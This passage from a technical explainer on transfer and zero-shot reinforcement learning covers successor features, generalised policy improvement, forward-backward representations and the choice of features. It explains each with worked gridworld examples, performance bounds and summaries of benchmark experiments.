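The possible loss is $4\epsilon$ with a discount factor of 1/2 but $200\epsilon$ with a discount factor of 0.99, so small errors can cause large losses in long tasks.

The theorem compares the new policy with the old ones, not with the best possible one. If the robot knew only the policy "always stay", both actions in cell 1 would have a value of 0, because moving once and then staying in cell 2 earns nothing. Generalised policy improvement would therefore not favour moving towards cell 3.

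A second theorem limits how far the new policy can fall short of the optimum when the agent has optimal policies for some earlier tasks. If $w$ is the new task, $w_j$ are the earlier ones and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of a feature vector, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w-w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big).$$

An agent should therefore do well on a task that closely resembles one it has solved. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the tasks become less alike. Suppose the ring has one feature per cell and the robot has an exact solution for a reward of 7 in cell 3. If the reward falls to 6, the bound allows a loss of 4 from a maximum return of 12, although the old policy is still optimal. If the reward of 7 moves to cell 1, the bound allows a loss of almost 40, although no policy can earn more than 14.

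### The first transfer experiments

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated four-room world. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, and on the way it could pick up objects of three types. The reward for each type was a random number between −1 and 1. These rewards changed every 20,000 steps, and each change created a new task, for 250 tasks in total. The agent stored a new set of successor features for each task and used generalised policy improvement to reuse the old ones.

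Its average return was more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, an earlier method that also draws on old policies. That method earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning, which learns the values for each task directly. These gains did not depend on exact features. Versions of the agent that learned their features from data collected during the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active in more of the world, which gave the agent more frequent signals to learn from.

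In a second experiment, an agent controlling a simulated two-jointed arm had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. As it trained on one target, its performance on all the others improved, including the eight it never practised. However, the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already built the test tasks into what the agent predicted. The experiment tested whether the agent could combine policies for four targets into policies for others, but not whether it could learn what to predict.

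### Rewards outside the features

The original guarantees assume that the features can express the new reward exactly. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, removed this assumption. For an arbitrary new reward $r$, the agent picks a reward $r_i$ that its features can express and uses generalised policy improvement for $r_i$. If it already has optimal policies for rewards $r_j$, its shortfall on the real task is at most

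$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lVert r-r_i\rVert_\infty + \min_j\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert_\infty + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference between two rewards on any transition. The first term measures what the features miss, and it is 0 when they can express the new reward. Barreto and colleagues take this to suggest that performance should degrade gracefully as tasks move away from what the features can express.

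The bound is informative only when some weighted sum of the features is close to the new reward. Suppose the features are still "in cell 3" and "lamp on", but the new reward is 1 in cell 2. With the lamp off in cell 2, both features are 0, so every weighted sum is 0 and misses the reward by 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the bound then allows a loss of at least 4. The best policy earns at most 2, so the guarantee would hold even for a robot that earned nothing.

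In the 2018 paper, Barreto and colleagues also propose using the rewards of earlier tasks as features. The agent then approximates a new reward as a weighted sum of old ones, and each successor feature is the value of one policy on one earlier task. This removes the need to design features by hand and makes the method easier to combine with deep networks. In a 3D world seen through first-person images, the method produced what they describe as very good policies for unseen tasks almost instantly. The features still depend on the choice of earlier tasks, and may ignore anything that didn't affect any of those tasks' rewards.

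### One network for many policies

Successor features belong to a particular policy, so an agent with a hundred policies needs a hundred sets. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of the field, lists this as a challenge for learning them. Borsa and colleagues replaced the separate sets with one network for universal successor features, $\psi(s,a,z)$, which takes a description $z$ of the policy as an extra input. They describe a policy by the weights of a task for which it is optimal. The value of policy $z$ on task $w$ is then

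$$Q(s,a,w,z) = \psi(s,a,z)^\top w.$$

In a UVFA, one input determines both the task and the policy. Here the two are separate, so the agent can estimate how well a policy meant for one task would do on another. It can also learn about policies for tasks it has never trained on, because the features observed during a transition do not depend on the task.

The smallest example is a traveller arriving in a new city. One place serves the best coffee and another the best food, and the traveller knows both. Several other places serve a mixture, but finding them takes time. The agent trains on two tasks, one that values only coffee and one that values only food, and neither makes the search worthwhile. An agent that applies generalised policy improvement to the two resulting policies never searches, even when the traveller wants both, because after a search each policy would still go to the place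 that is best for its own training task. The universal version also trains on policies for random mixtures of coffee and food, and it becomes nearly optimal across the test tasks.

The larger experiment took place in a simulated 3D room containing TVs, balls, hats and balloons. Four features recorded which type of object the agent had just picked up. The agent trained on four tasks, each rewarding one type, and then faced new combinations of rewards without further learning. Some of the new tasks included negative rewards for certain objects, although none of the training tasks had.

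All the methods generalised fairly well, and agents with universal successor features did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. At first, the best results came from combining the four training policies. Adding the network's own policy for the new task sometimes worsened the results, probably because its predictions for unfamiliar policies were less accurate. When Borsa and colleagues trained the network on a wider range of policies, using only its policy for the new task worked almost as well as combining the training policies. However, the agent received the object features directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding good features in camera images.

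The approach has lasted. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still builds on the linear reward and the policy description.

### What the agent keeps

Since $M = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, an agent that knows $M$ exactly can recover the transition probabilities under its policy as $P = (I - M^{-1})/\gamma$. This does not give the agent the dynamics of every action. For example, on the lampless ring under "always stay", $M$ is twice the identity matrix. The agent can tell from this that staying keeps the robot in its cell, but not which cell lies clockwise of it.

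Separate tables for each first action contain much more. Lehnert and Littman define $M_a$ as the expected visits when the agent takes action $a$ once and then follows the policy. If $P_a$ contains the transition probabilities for that action, then

$$M_a = I + \gamma P_a M \quad\text{and so}\quad P_a = \frac{(M_a-I)M^{-1}}{\gamma}.$$

On the ring, even the policy "always stay" is enough to recover the dynamics. With a discount factor of 1/2, the table for moving first is $I + P_{\text{move}}$, so subtracting $I$ gives the transition matrix for moving. An agent with exact tables for every action therefore has the complete dynamics, even though it has counted visits under only one policy.

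This calculation needs a separate count for every state. A handful of features is usually too few to recover the dynamics, and the information about the dynamics that remains depends on both the features and the policy. Neither of the earlier features, "in cell 3" and "lamp on", distinguishes cell 1 from cell 2, but under "always clockwise" the expected count for cell 3 is 2/7 from cell 1 and 4/7 from cell 2. The successor features separate the two cells because cell 2 is closer to cell 3. Under "always stay", the count is 0 from both cells, so the difference disappears.

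Successor features can keep distinctions that the base features lack, but only when those distinctions affect the base features later. If the wallpaper never affects a base feature, the agent doesn't need to represent the wallpaper to predict the features. Successor features may also keep a distinction that no weighting of the base features can reward. Under "always clockwise", the robot's predictions differ between cells 1 and 2, but no pair of weights on its two features rewards it only for being in cell 2.

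*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this dependence on $\phi$ the curse of $\phi$. It adds that training the features separately does not guarantee that their successor features will be easy to estimate, so errors from the two stages can add up. Predictive state representations avoid the problem, but they must also track details that may be irrelevant to the task, such as wallpaper.

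### Between model-free and model-based learning

A model-free agent learns the value of particular behaviour without learning to predict what each action leads to. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of any sequence of actions and uses those predictions to plan. Lehnert and Littman show that successor features share properties with both.

An equivalence has been proved for two model-free learners whose predictions are linear in a fixed set of features that expresses the reward exactly. One learner estimates Q-values directly, while the other estimates successor features and multiplies them by the correct reward weights. If they start with matching values and apply the same kind of update to the same experience, their value estimates agree at every step. Under these conditions, successor features bring no advantage on a single fixed reward, but they help when the weights change.

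Lehnert and Littman connect successor features with model-based learning by learning the state representation instead of taking it as given. They train a representation $\phi(s)$ to predict the next reward and its own successor features. For each action, one matrix must map $\phi(s)$ to the expected discounted sum of future representations. If the representation assigns each state to one of a finite number of classes and meets both conditions exactly, the classes form a bisimulation. Checking the conditions for one policy defined on the classes is enough, because they then hold for all other such policies.

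Representations made of arbitrary real numbers allow a looser form of merging. In a reward-predictive abstraction, the representation of a state determines the expected reward at each step of every possible sequence of actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s,a_1,\dots,a_t] = g_t(\phi(s),a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Lehnert and Littman illustrate this with a grid of nine cells in which entering the right-hand column earns a reward. Three classes, one for each column, are enough to predict the rewards of any route.

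Unlike bisimulation, this rule can merge states that differ in risk. Suppose state A leads to a steady reward of 0.5, while state B leads with equal probability to a steady reward of 1 or to no reward. The expected rewards are the same, so the rule can merge A and B, but a bisimulation must keep them separate.

Lehnert and Littman argue that such a representation can predict the value of any policy defined on it, but a small change to their example shows that this can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose B leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. In each room, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the rewarded action differs between the rooms. A leads to a room where either action gives 0.5. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance then earns 0.5 on average from both states, but an agent that sees which room it has entered can earn 1 every time from B. If its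 representation merges A and B, the agent cannot tell that B is the better starting state.

Abstractions based on values can lose more. In another example, two states have different best actions but the same Q-values under random behaviour, because the random choices average out the difference. An agent that keeps only those Q-values merges the states and can no longer represent the optimal policy.

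Lehnert and Littman tested value-based and reward-predictive abstractions by learning them in one grid maze and reusing them, unchanged, in another with different barriers and goals. The value-based abstraction had merged distant corners that had similar values in the first maze, and the agent almost never found a good policy with it in the second. The reward-predictive abstraction mostly merged neighbouring cells, so it roughly preserved location. With it, the agent often found a good policy from less data than an agent needed to learn the new maze cell by cell. The training data covered every state and action in these small worlds, and such coverage would be hard to achieve for a robot.

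An experiment with a combination lock shows the limits of the reward-predictive abstraction. The lock has three dials with five digits each, which makes 125 states. During training, the right-hand dial spins at random and the reward depends only on the other two, so the abstraction leaves out the right-hand dial and groups the states into 25 classes. When Lehnert and Littman changed the winning combination and reversed the direction of the left-hand dial, the abstraction still sped up learning considerably. They then made the middle dial spin at random and the right-hand dial count towards the combination. With the same abstraction, the agent now learned more slowly than it did without one, because the abstraction left out the position of the right-hand dial, which the new reward depended on.

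## Forward-backward representations and acting on a new reward at once

Successor features work only for rewards close to a weighted sum of the base features, which someone has to choose before the tasks are known. Forward-backward (FB) representations use learned features instead. The agent learns a compressed prediction of which states it will visit, and this compression produces the features for describing rewards. The agent can then turn a new reward into a short vector and act on it without further learning or planning, which researchers call zero-shot reinforcement learning.

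### The successor measure

The successor representation has one column for each state, which doesn't work in a continuous space. The chance that a robot will stand at one exact point is usually 0, so a table of visits to single points would contain almost nothing but zeros. The successor measure counts visits to regions instead. For a policy $\pi$ and any set of states $X$, it is

$$M^\pi(s,a,X)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_{t+1}\in X\mid s,a,\pi).$$

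The count of visits starts with the state after the first action. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) gives the formal definition for general state spaces, extending Dayan's definition for finite ones. The Q-function for any reward is the reward summed (or integrated) over the expected visits.

A network can't store a number for every region, so it learns a density. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of states in the training data. The density at a state $s^+$ is the expected discounted number of visits near $s^+$ divided by the share of the data that lies there.

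### From a reward to a policy

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate this density by the inner product of two learned vectors:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+).$$

The forward vector $F$ describes where the agent will go from $s$ after action $a$, and the backward vector $B$ describes how the agent can get to $s^+$. Both have $d$ numbers, often 50 or 100. The task vector $z$ also has $d$ numbers and selects one policy from a family:

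$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

To encode a new reward $r$, the agent averages the reward times $B$ over the data, which gives $z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)B(s)]$. It then follows the policy for $z_r$. If the factorisation is exact, two lines show why this works:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)=\sum_{s^+}M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)\,r(s^+)=F(s,a,z)^\top\sum_{s^+}\rho(s^+)B(s^+)r(s^+)=F(s,a,z)^\top z_r,$$

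$$\text{so for } z=z_r:\qquad Q_r^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a)=F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r.$$

By definition, $\pi_{z_r}$ chooses the action that maximises the right-hand side. It therefore takes the best action according to its own Q-function, as the Bellman optimality equation requires. Touati and Ollivier proved that if $F$ and $B$ meet both conditions exactly for every $z$, then $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for every bounded reward $r$, and $Q^*(s,a)=F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$.

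The lampless ring has an exact solution with three dimensions. Suppose each cell supplies a third of the data, and let $B$ for cell $i$ have a 3 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The task vector $z$ then equals the reward vector, so a reward of 7 in cell 3 gives $z=(0,0,7)$. $F$ lists the expected discounted visits to each cell under the best policy for $z$. With a discount factor of 1/2, moving first from cell 1 gives $F=(0,1,1)$, and staying first gives $F=(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The inner products with $z$ are 7 and 3.5, so the robot moves.

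The theorem covers objectives that are sums of rewards. Other objectives, such as spending equal time in two rooms, depend on the whole pattern of visits, and the best policy for them may have to choose actions at random. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that standard FB may fail to return such a policy.

### Training without rewards

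The training data consists of transitions $(s,a,s')$ without rewards, and any exploration method can supply them. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of transitions, a task vector $z$ for each, and some unrelated states $s^+$ from the same data. It then updates $F$ and $B$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^\top\bar B(s^+)\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\big].$$

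*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) uses this form, which comes from a Bellman equation for the successor measure. In that equation, the expected visits to $s^+$ equal the probability that $s^+$ comes next, plus $\gamma$ times the expected visits from the next state onwards.

The squared term compares the density predicted from the current state with $\gamma$ times the density predicted from the next state. By itself, it would be smallest if every prediction were 0. The term with the factor $-2$ prevents this by lowering the loss when the inner product is large for the state that came next.

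This term comes from expanding the squared Bellman error, which contains the ratio $P(s^+\mid s,a)/\rho(s^+)$. Averaging over states drawn from $\rho$ cancels the denominator and leaves an average over observed next states, so the agent needs samples but no formula for $P$ or $\rho$. The bars mark slowly changing copies of the networks, which the algorithm treats as fixed targets to keep training stable.

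Doubling $F$ and halving $B$ leaves their product unchanged, so another loss term keeps $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ close to the identity matrix. Touati and colleagues also add a loss that focuses on $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, the only part of $F$ that the policy uses, but found it made only a modest difference.

The last step updates the policy. If there are only a few actions, the agent can compare $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ for all of them. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, a separate network learns to output an action that makes this value high.

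### What the agent stores

A world model stores one-step dynamics, so the agent still has to plan when a new reward arrives. Before the reward is known, FB learns a summary of where each policy in its family leads in the long run, without generating the states in between. When a new reward arrives, the agent computes one average, and then choosing each action takes one pass through the policy network.

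In exchange, $F$ has to represent much more than a world model does. Touati and colleagues point out that a world model learns only one-step transitions, which are the same for every policy, whereas FB has to summarise the long-term future for a wide range of policies. They leave open how far FB can scale.

If the designer knows that rewards will depend only on certain aspects of the state, $B$ can take only those aspects as input. In their Ms. Pac-Man experiment, Touati and Ollivier gave $F$ the screen images but $B$ only the player's position. The theorem then covers every reward that is a function of position, including non-linear functions. $F$ also doesn't have to predict irrelevant details such as wallpaper, as it would if $B$ took the full state as input.

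The same paper also shows how to write a task vector by hand. The agent uses $z=B(g)$ to reach a state $g$, subtracts a multiple of $B(f)$ to avoid a state $f$ on the way, and adds the backward vectors of two goals to reach the nearer one. The combined vector selects its own policy because $F$ also takes $z$ as an input. Simply adding the Q-functions for the two goals would not work, since each is computed for a policy that heads for its own goal.

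Trained agents carried out tasks of this kind in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pac-Man. The evidence for the combined tasks is example paths and value maps. For single goals, Touati and Ollivier measured success rates, and FB with enough dimensions matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals.

### What a short vector loses

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact factorisation needs at least one dimension for each state-action pair if rewards can depend on both. This is because the successor measure of a finite world is an invertible matrix, and a product of two matrices with inner dimension $d$ has rank at most $d$. The lampless ring with its two actions would need six dimensions for such rewards. A continuous space would need infinitely many, so no finite network can represent the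 exact solution.

With a finite $d$, the agent represents a reward by only $d$ averages. Two rewards with the same averages lead to the same policy, and a reward uncorrelated with every component of $B$ gives $z=0$, the same as no reward. Touati and colleagues state that optimality then holds only for rewards that are weighted sums of the components of $B$. These rewards form a $d$-dimensional family, as do the rewards covered by $d$ successor features. FB's advantage is that $d$ can grow without anyone designing more features.

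Touati and Ollivier also prove that if training is imperfect but the average error in the predicted density is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most $3\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a maximum absolute reward of 1, this bound is $150\varepsilon$. Zheng and colleagues prove that with too few dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. The two results are compatible because Touati and Ollivier's bound also grows without limit as the reward grows.

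A small $d$ can still do better than the guarantee. Touati and colleagues consider a ring of $n$ cells where a robot can move in both directions. With just two features, the sine and cosine of the robot's position, successor features give an optimal policy for reaching any cell, even though the $n$ goal rewards don't fit into a two-dimensional family. The approximate reward is smooth and peaks at the goal cell, so the robot still moves in the right direction.

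A representation with too few dimensions loses fine detail first. In Touati and Ollivier's four-room grid, an agent using a 25-dimensional representation often stopped right next to its goal instead of on it. Such an error might be acceptable for a delivery robot in a corridor but not at the top of a staircase.

### The first broad comparison

The 2021 experiments mostly concerned reaching goals. Touati and colleagues tested zero-shot methods much more broadly, on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot. They compared FB with successor features built on ten different kinds of base features. Nearly every method trained on three datasets, each collected by a different exploration algorithm, and received rewards only afterwards. Outside the maze, each task was defined by 10,000 states labelled with rewards.

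They compared each method with an ordinary agent that trained on the same data with the task's rewards included. FB reached 81% of that agent's performance on average, and 85% on data collected by an exploration method called random network distillation. Successor features came closest to FB when they used Laplacian features, reaching 74%. Laplacian features change as little as possible from one state to the next while staying distinct from one another. The table gives some of the scores on the random network distillation data.

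| Task | FB | Laplacian features | Autoencoder features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, reach a goal | 710 | 707 | 4 | 9 |
| Walker, run | 388 | 299 | 167 | 96 |
| Cheetah, run | 247 | 50 | 68 | 64 |
| Four-legged robot, jump | 651 | 490 | 474 | 770 |

The autoencoder learns features from which it can reconstruct the state, so they should lose little information, but they failed in the maze. Touati and colleagues explain that position coordinates already describe the maze well, so training doesn't push the autoencoder to learn anything else. But a weighted sum of coordinates can only reward going in one direction, so it can't be highest at a point in the middle of a room. This kind of zero-shot agent therefore needs features that both keep the information about the state and make the reward a simple function of them.

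Random features beat FB at jumping. All the environments were deterministic and small by later standards. The percentages also depend on the ordinary agent used as the baseline. On one dataset, that agent did so poorly with the four-legged robot that a mediocre zero-shot score looked good by comparison.

### Does training settle down?

In FB training, $F$ predicts visits under the policy $\pi_z$, but $\pi_z$ is itself defined through $F$, so every change to $F$ also changes what it has to predict. For a fixed policy, each Bellman update shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge. Zheng and colleagues show that this argument fails for FB, and whether FB converges remains an open problem.

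In a test world with three states and three actions, where the right answers could be calculated, FB's predicted densities were still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. The proposed alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the behaviour that produced the data, so its $F$ no longer depends on $z$. The agent then improves on the recorded behaviour once for each task. All of one-step FB's measured errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps, although predicting one fixed policy is an easier problem.

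On average across ten benchmark domains, one-step FB scored 1.4 times as high as FB. The largest gain was with the four-legged robot, from 246 to 645, while the walker's score fell slightly, from 400 to 379. Both methods did badly at moving a cube with a robot arm (2% and 3% success), while a method that learns distances between states reached 30%.

The size of these gains depends heavily on the baseline. In Touati and colleagues' earlier test, FB averaged about 606 on one dataset and 222 on another across the four-legged robot's four tasks. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because published results on these benchmarks were inconsistent.

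One round of improvement can also be too little, as it was for the robot on the ring that knew only the policy "always stay". The success of one-step FB suggests that the benchmark data already contains behaviour good enough for one round to produce an effective policy.

### Which task vectors to train on

The agent can't train on every task vector $z$, so the designer has to choose a distribution to sample from. Touati and colleagues drew half of their task vectors at random from a sphere and set the other half to $B(s)$, the vector for reaching state $s$, with $s$ drawn at random from the data. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) still uses this mix.

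Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that random directions make poor training tasks. Under a task vector $z$, a policy's return is the inner product of $z$ with the policy's total discounted features. A robot's body and surroundings limit which totals it can achieve, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any small set of directions. Most random tasks therefore give nearly the same return to every policy. If $z$ has length 1 and $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ measure how much the achievable totals vary in each direction, the average variance of returns between policies is

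$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i,$$

which goes to 0 as $d$ grows.

Part of this effect is only a matter of scale. If $z$ keeps length 1, the rewards also shrink as $d$ grows. Touati and colleagues used vectors of length $\sqrt d$, which removes the factor $1/d$. Direction still matters, because a vector aligned with achievable behaviour separates good policies from bad ones better than a random vector of the same length.

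Bendib and colleagues make each task vector from a segment of recorded behaviour by summing its discounted features and scaling the result to length 1. This improved zero-shot performance by 20% on average across several environments and methods. They note that the benchmark tasks are plausible movements, such as jumps and flips, which the data probably contains. The gain thus comes from guessing correctly that future tasks will resemble recorded behaviour, and it could be smaller for rewards that require behaviour missing from the data.

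An agent that collects its own data must also choose which task vector $z$ to follow while exploring. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that when a simulated four-legged robot followed random task vectors, its data became less and less varied, which made its policies worse. Their method favours vectors for states the robot has rarely reached. Combined with a term that encourages natural movement, and without using any recorded animal or human motion, it produced policies that worked on a real robot.

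### Finding a better vector for the task

The formula $z_r=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$ is a form of least-squares regression. It gives the weights that bring a weighted sum of the features $(\mathbb{E}[BB^\top])^{-1}B(s)$ closest to the reward on average over the data. If the features can't express the reward exactly, the closest fit may lead to the wrong behaviour.

Suppose a single feature equals 1 in 98% of the data, where the reward is 0.1, and −1 in the remaining 2%, where the reward is 1. The best fit is $z=0.98\times0.1-0.02\times1=0.078$. The reconstructed reward is then 0.078 in the common states and −0.078 in the high-reward states, so the agent avoids the states it should seek.

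Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, address this problem without retraining the agent. They start from the least-squares vector and divide the labelled states into a high-reward and a low-reward group. They then adjust $z$ by gradient steps to raise the lowest reconstructed rewards in the high-reward group and lower the highest ones in the low-reward group, with a penalty for moving far from the least-squares fit to the rewards. In the example, separating the groups correctly requires a negative $z$.

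With FB, the method raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% in a medium maze and from 52.4% to 63.5% in a large one. In the large maze with only short recorded runs, the rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%. On tasks that give rewards throughout rather than only at a goal, the method improved results on 18 of 20 locomotion tasks and 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks.

The approach assumes that rewards that rank states similarly lead to similar behaviour. Tu and colleagues present this as an observation, not a theorem, and it can fail. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward was 1 in cell 1 and 0.95 in cell 2, and a robot in cell 2 did best to stay. If the reward in cell 2 drops to 0.5, the ranking is the same, but the robot should go round to cell 1. This is why the penalty that keeps $z$ close to the original fit matters. Tu and colleagues found that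 it helps most when rewards are dense.

The policy for the inferred vector may also lead the robot into situations that the data barely covers, where $F$ is unreliable. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, apply an off-policy correction at test time. If $w_z(s)$ is how much more often policy $\pi_z$ visits a state than the data does, the average of $w_z(s)r(s)$ over the data estimates the policy's return without running it. Earlier methods had to learn this ratio separately for each policy, but FB already contains it:

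$$w_z(s)\approx(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big]^\top B(s),$$

where the average is over starting states and first actions. The agent can then search for the $z$ with the highest estimated return. Penalties keep the ratios from varying too much and $z$ from moving far from its initial value.

Inserting the ratio into the estimate gives $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[F(s_0,a_0,z)]^\top z_r$, which is FB's prediction of how well policy $z$ would do on the new task. If $F$ and $B$ were exact, the original vector $z_r$ would be the best choice, so the search can help only when they are inexact. But its estimates come from the same inexact networks, so its reliability depends largely on the penalties.

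Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent improvements in locomotion, long mazes and humanoid motion tracking. Their method searches for a better $z$ using only recorded data and leaves the networks unchanged, whereas two earlier methods that also search for a better $z$ need new experience in the environment. The search brings back some of the test-time computation that FB was meant to remove.

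## Which features to keep when the task is unknown

An agent with only $d$ features treats all rewards with the same $d$-number description as one task. Choosing the features therefore means guessing which rewards the agent will face. Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024) make the general point in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* that any finite description of tasks has to trade off some tasks for others. Forward-backward training makes this guess indirectly, by compressing the successor measure, while other methods make it more explicitly.

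### A corridor of three cells

Take a corridor of three cells in a row. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes which cells are neighbours. It has each cell's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each neighbouring pair:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a vector $f$ assigns a number to each cell, $f^\top L f$ is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. It is small when $f$ changes slowly along the corridor. An eigenvector of $L$ is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The corridor has three:

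| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | The same everywhere |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | A steady slope from one end to the other |
| (1, −2, 1) | 3 | The middle against the two ends |

Laplacian features are the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues. An agent with room for two would keep (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). If the reward is 1 in the left-hand cell only, the closest weighted sum of these features is (5/6, 1/3, −1/6). This approximation is inaccurate, but it is highest in the left-hand cell, so the agent goes there.

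If the reward is 1 in the middle cell only, the weights are 1/3 and 0, and the reconstructed reward is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Every policy earns the same under a constant reward, so the agent has no basis for choosing one. Keeping (1, 1, 1) and (1, −2, 1) instead would reconstruct this reward exactly, but the reward for the left-hand goal would become (1/2, 0, 1/2), and the agent could not tell which end to go to.

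The problem arises partly because the constant feature, (1, 1, 1), takes up one of the two places. Adding a constant to a reward never changes which policy is best, so an agent could drop this feature, keep the other two and serve all three goals. In a corridor of a hundred cells, however, dropping it frees only one place, and the agent still has to choose among the other 99 patterns.

### The best features for three kinds of unknown task

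Laplacian features favour rewards that change slowly, but this alone doesn't show that slow changes are worth keeping. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) instead derived the features that maximise the agent's expected performance. This requires a prior over rewards, a probability distribution over the tasks that might arrive.

Ollivier's analysis uses three priors meant to assume as little as possible. Under the first, the task is to reach one randomly chosen goal. Under the second, every state-action pair gets an independent random reward from a Gaussian distribution. Under the third, a random number of rewards are scattered around the world, each with a random size and sign. Goals come from the training data, and the rewards tend to be larger in places the data rarely covers.

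The agent has a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the one that collected the data, and learns successor features for that policy only. When a reward arrives, it projects the reward onto its features and computes an estimate $\hat Q$ of the reference policy's Q-function. It then shifts the reference policy towards actions with higher estimates:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat Q(s,a)/T}.$$

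The temperature $T$ also sets a penalty for departing from the reference policy. With a large $T$, the agent makes only small changes.

How much it gains depends on the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is the Q-value of an action minus the average Q-value of the reference policy's choices in that state. If $\hat A$ is the agent's estimate and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the mean square over the data, the gain in penalised return over the reference policy is approximately

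$$\frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\Big(\lVert A\rVert^2-\lVert \hat A-A\rVert^2\Big).$$

The agent therefore loses return exactly to the extent that it misjudges the advantages. A feature is worth keeping if the choice of action would matter a great deal when that feature is the reward. The best $d$ features are the $d$ mutually orthogonal rewards with the largest advantages for their size, and Ollivier proves that these features are the same under all three priors.

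The three priors favour the same features because the approximate gain is quadratic in the reward, so each prior affects it only through the average product of the rewards in two places. These averages are identical for random goals and Gaussian rewards. Scattered rewards add only a constant, which gives no action an advantage over another. The three priors cover very different tasks, but none makes neighbouring places likely to have similar rewards. A prior that did could favour other features.

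In a deterministic environment, the best features have an explicit formula. Let $P$ hold the reference policy's transition probabilities between state-action pairs, and let $M=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ be its successor representation. Let $M^*$ be the same matrix for the process run backwards in time. The best features are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

$$M+M^*-(1-\gamma^2)\,M^*M.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the last term drops out, leaving $M+M^*$. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are rewards that vary slowly over long distances. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the best features become the eigenvectors of $P^*P$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which describe short-range differences. An agent that maximizes only the next reward has to compare the actions available in its current state. One such feature in the corridor is 1 for going left from the middle cell, −1 for going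 right from it, and 0 for everything else.

In the corridor, suppose the reference policy moves left or right at random and stays put when it bumps into an end, and suppose rewards depend only on the cell. With $\gamma=0.9$ and features scaled to a mean square of 1, the slope (1, 0, −1) has a mean squared advantage of about 2.0, the pattern (1, −2, 1) has about 0.29, and the constant has 0. In a very long corridor, the mean squared advantage is largest for a wave that repeats about every 14 cells when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about every 44 cells when it is 0.99. The discount factor thus sets the spatial scale of the features, even though it describes the agent's patience rather than the corridor's layout.

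Laplacian features are the eigenvectors of $\Delta+\Delta^*$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $\Delta=I-\gamma P$. They match the eigenvectors of $M+M^*$ if the process looks the same forwards and backwards, which is almost never true of a moving body. A rolling robot, for example, would have to reverse its velocity in a single action to retrace its last step. The backward vectors of FB also differ from the optimal features. Ollivier suggests that both methods still come closer to the optimum than the others that Touati and colleagues compared, which may explain why they performed best in that comparison.

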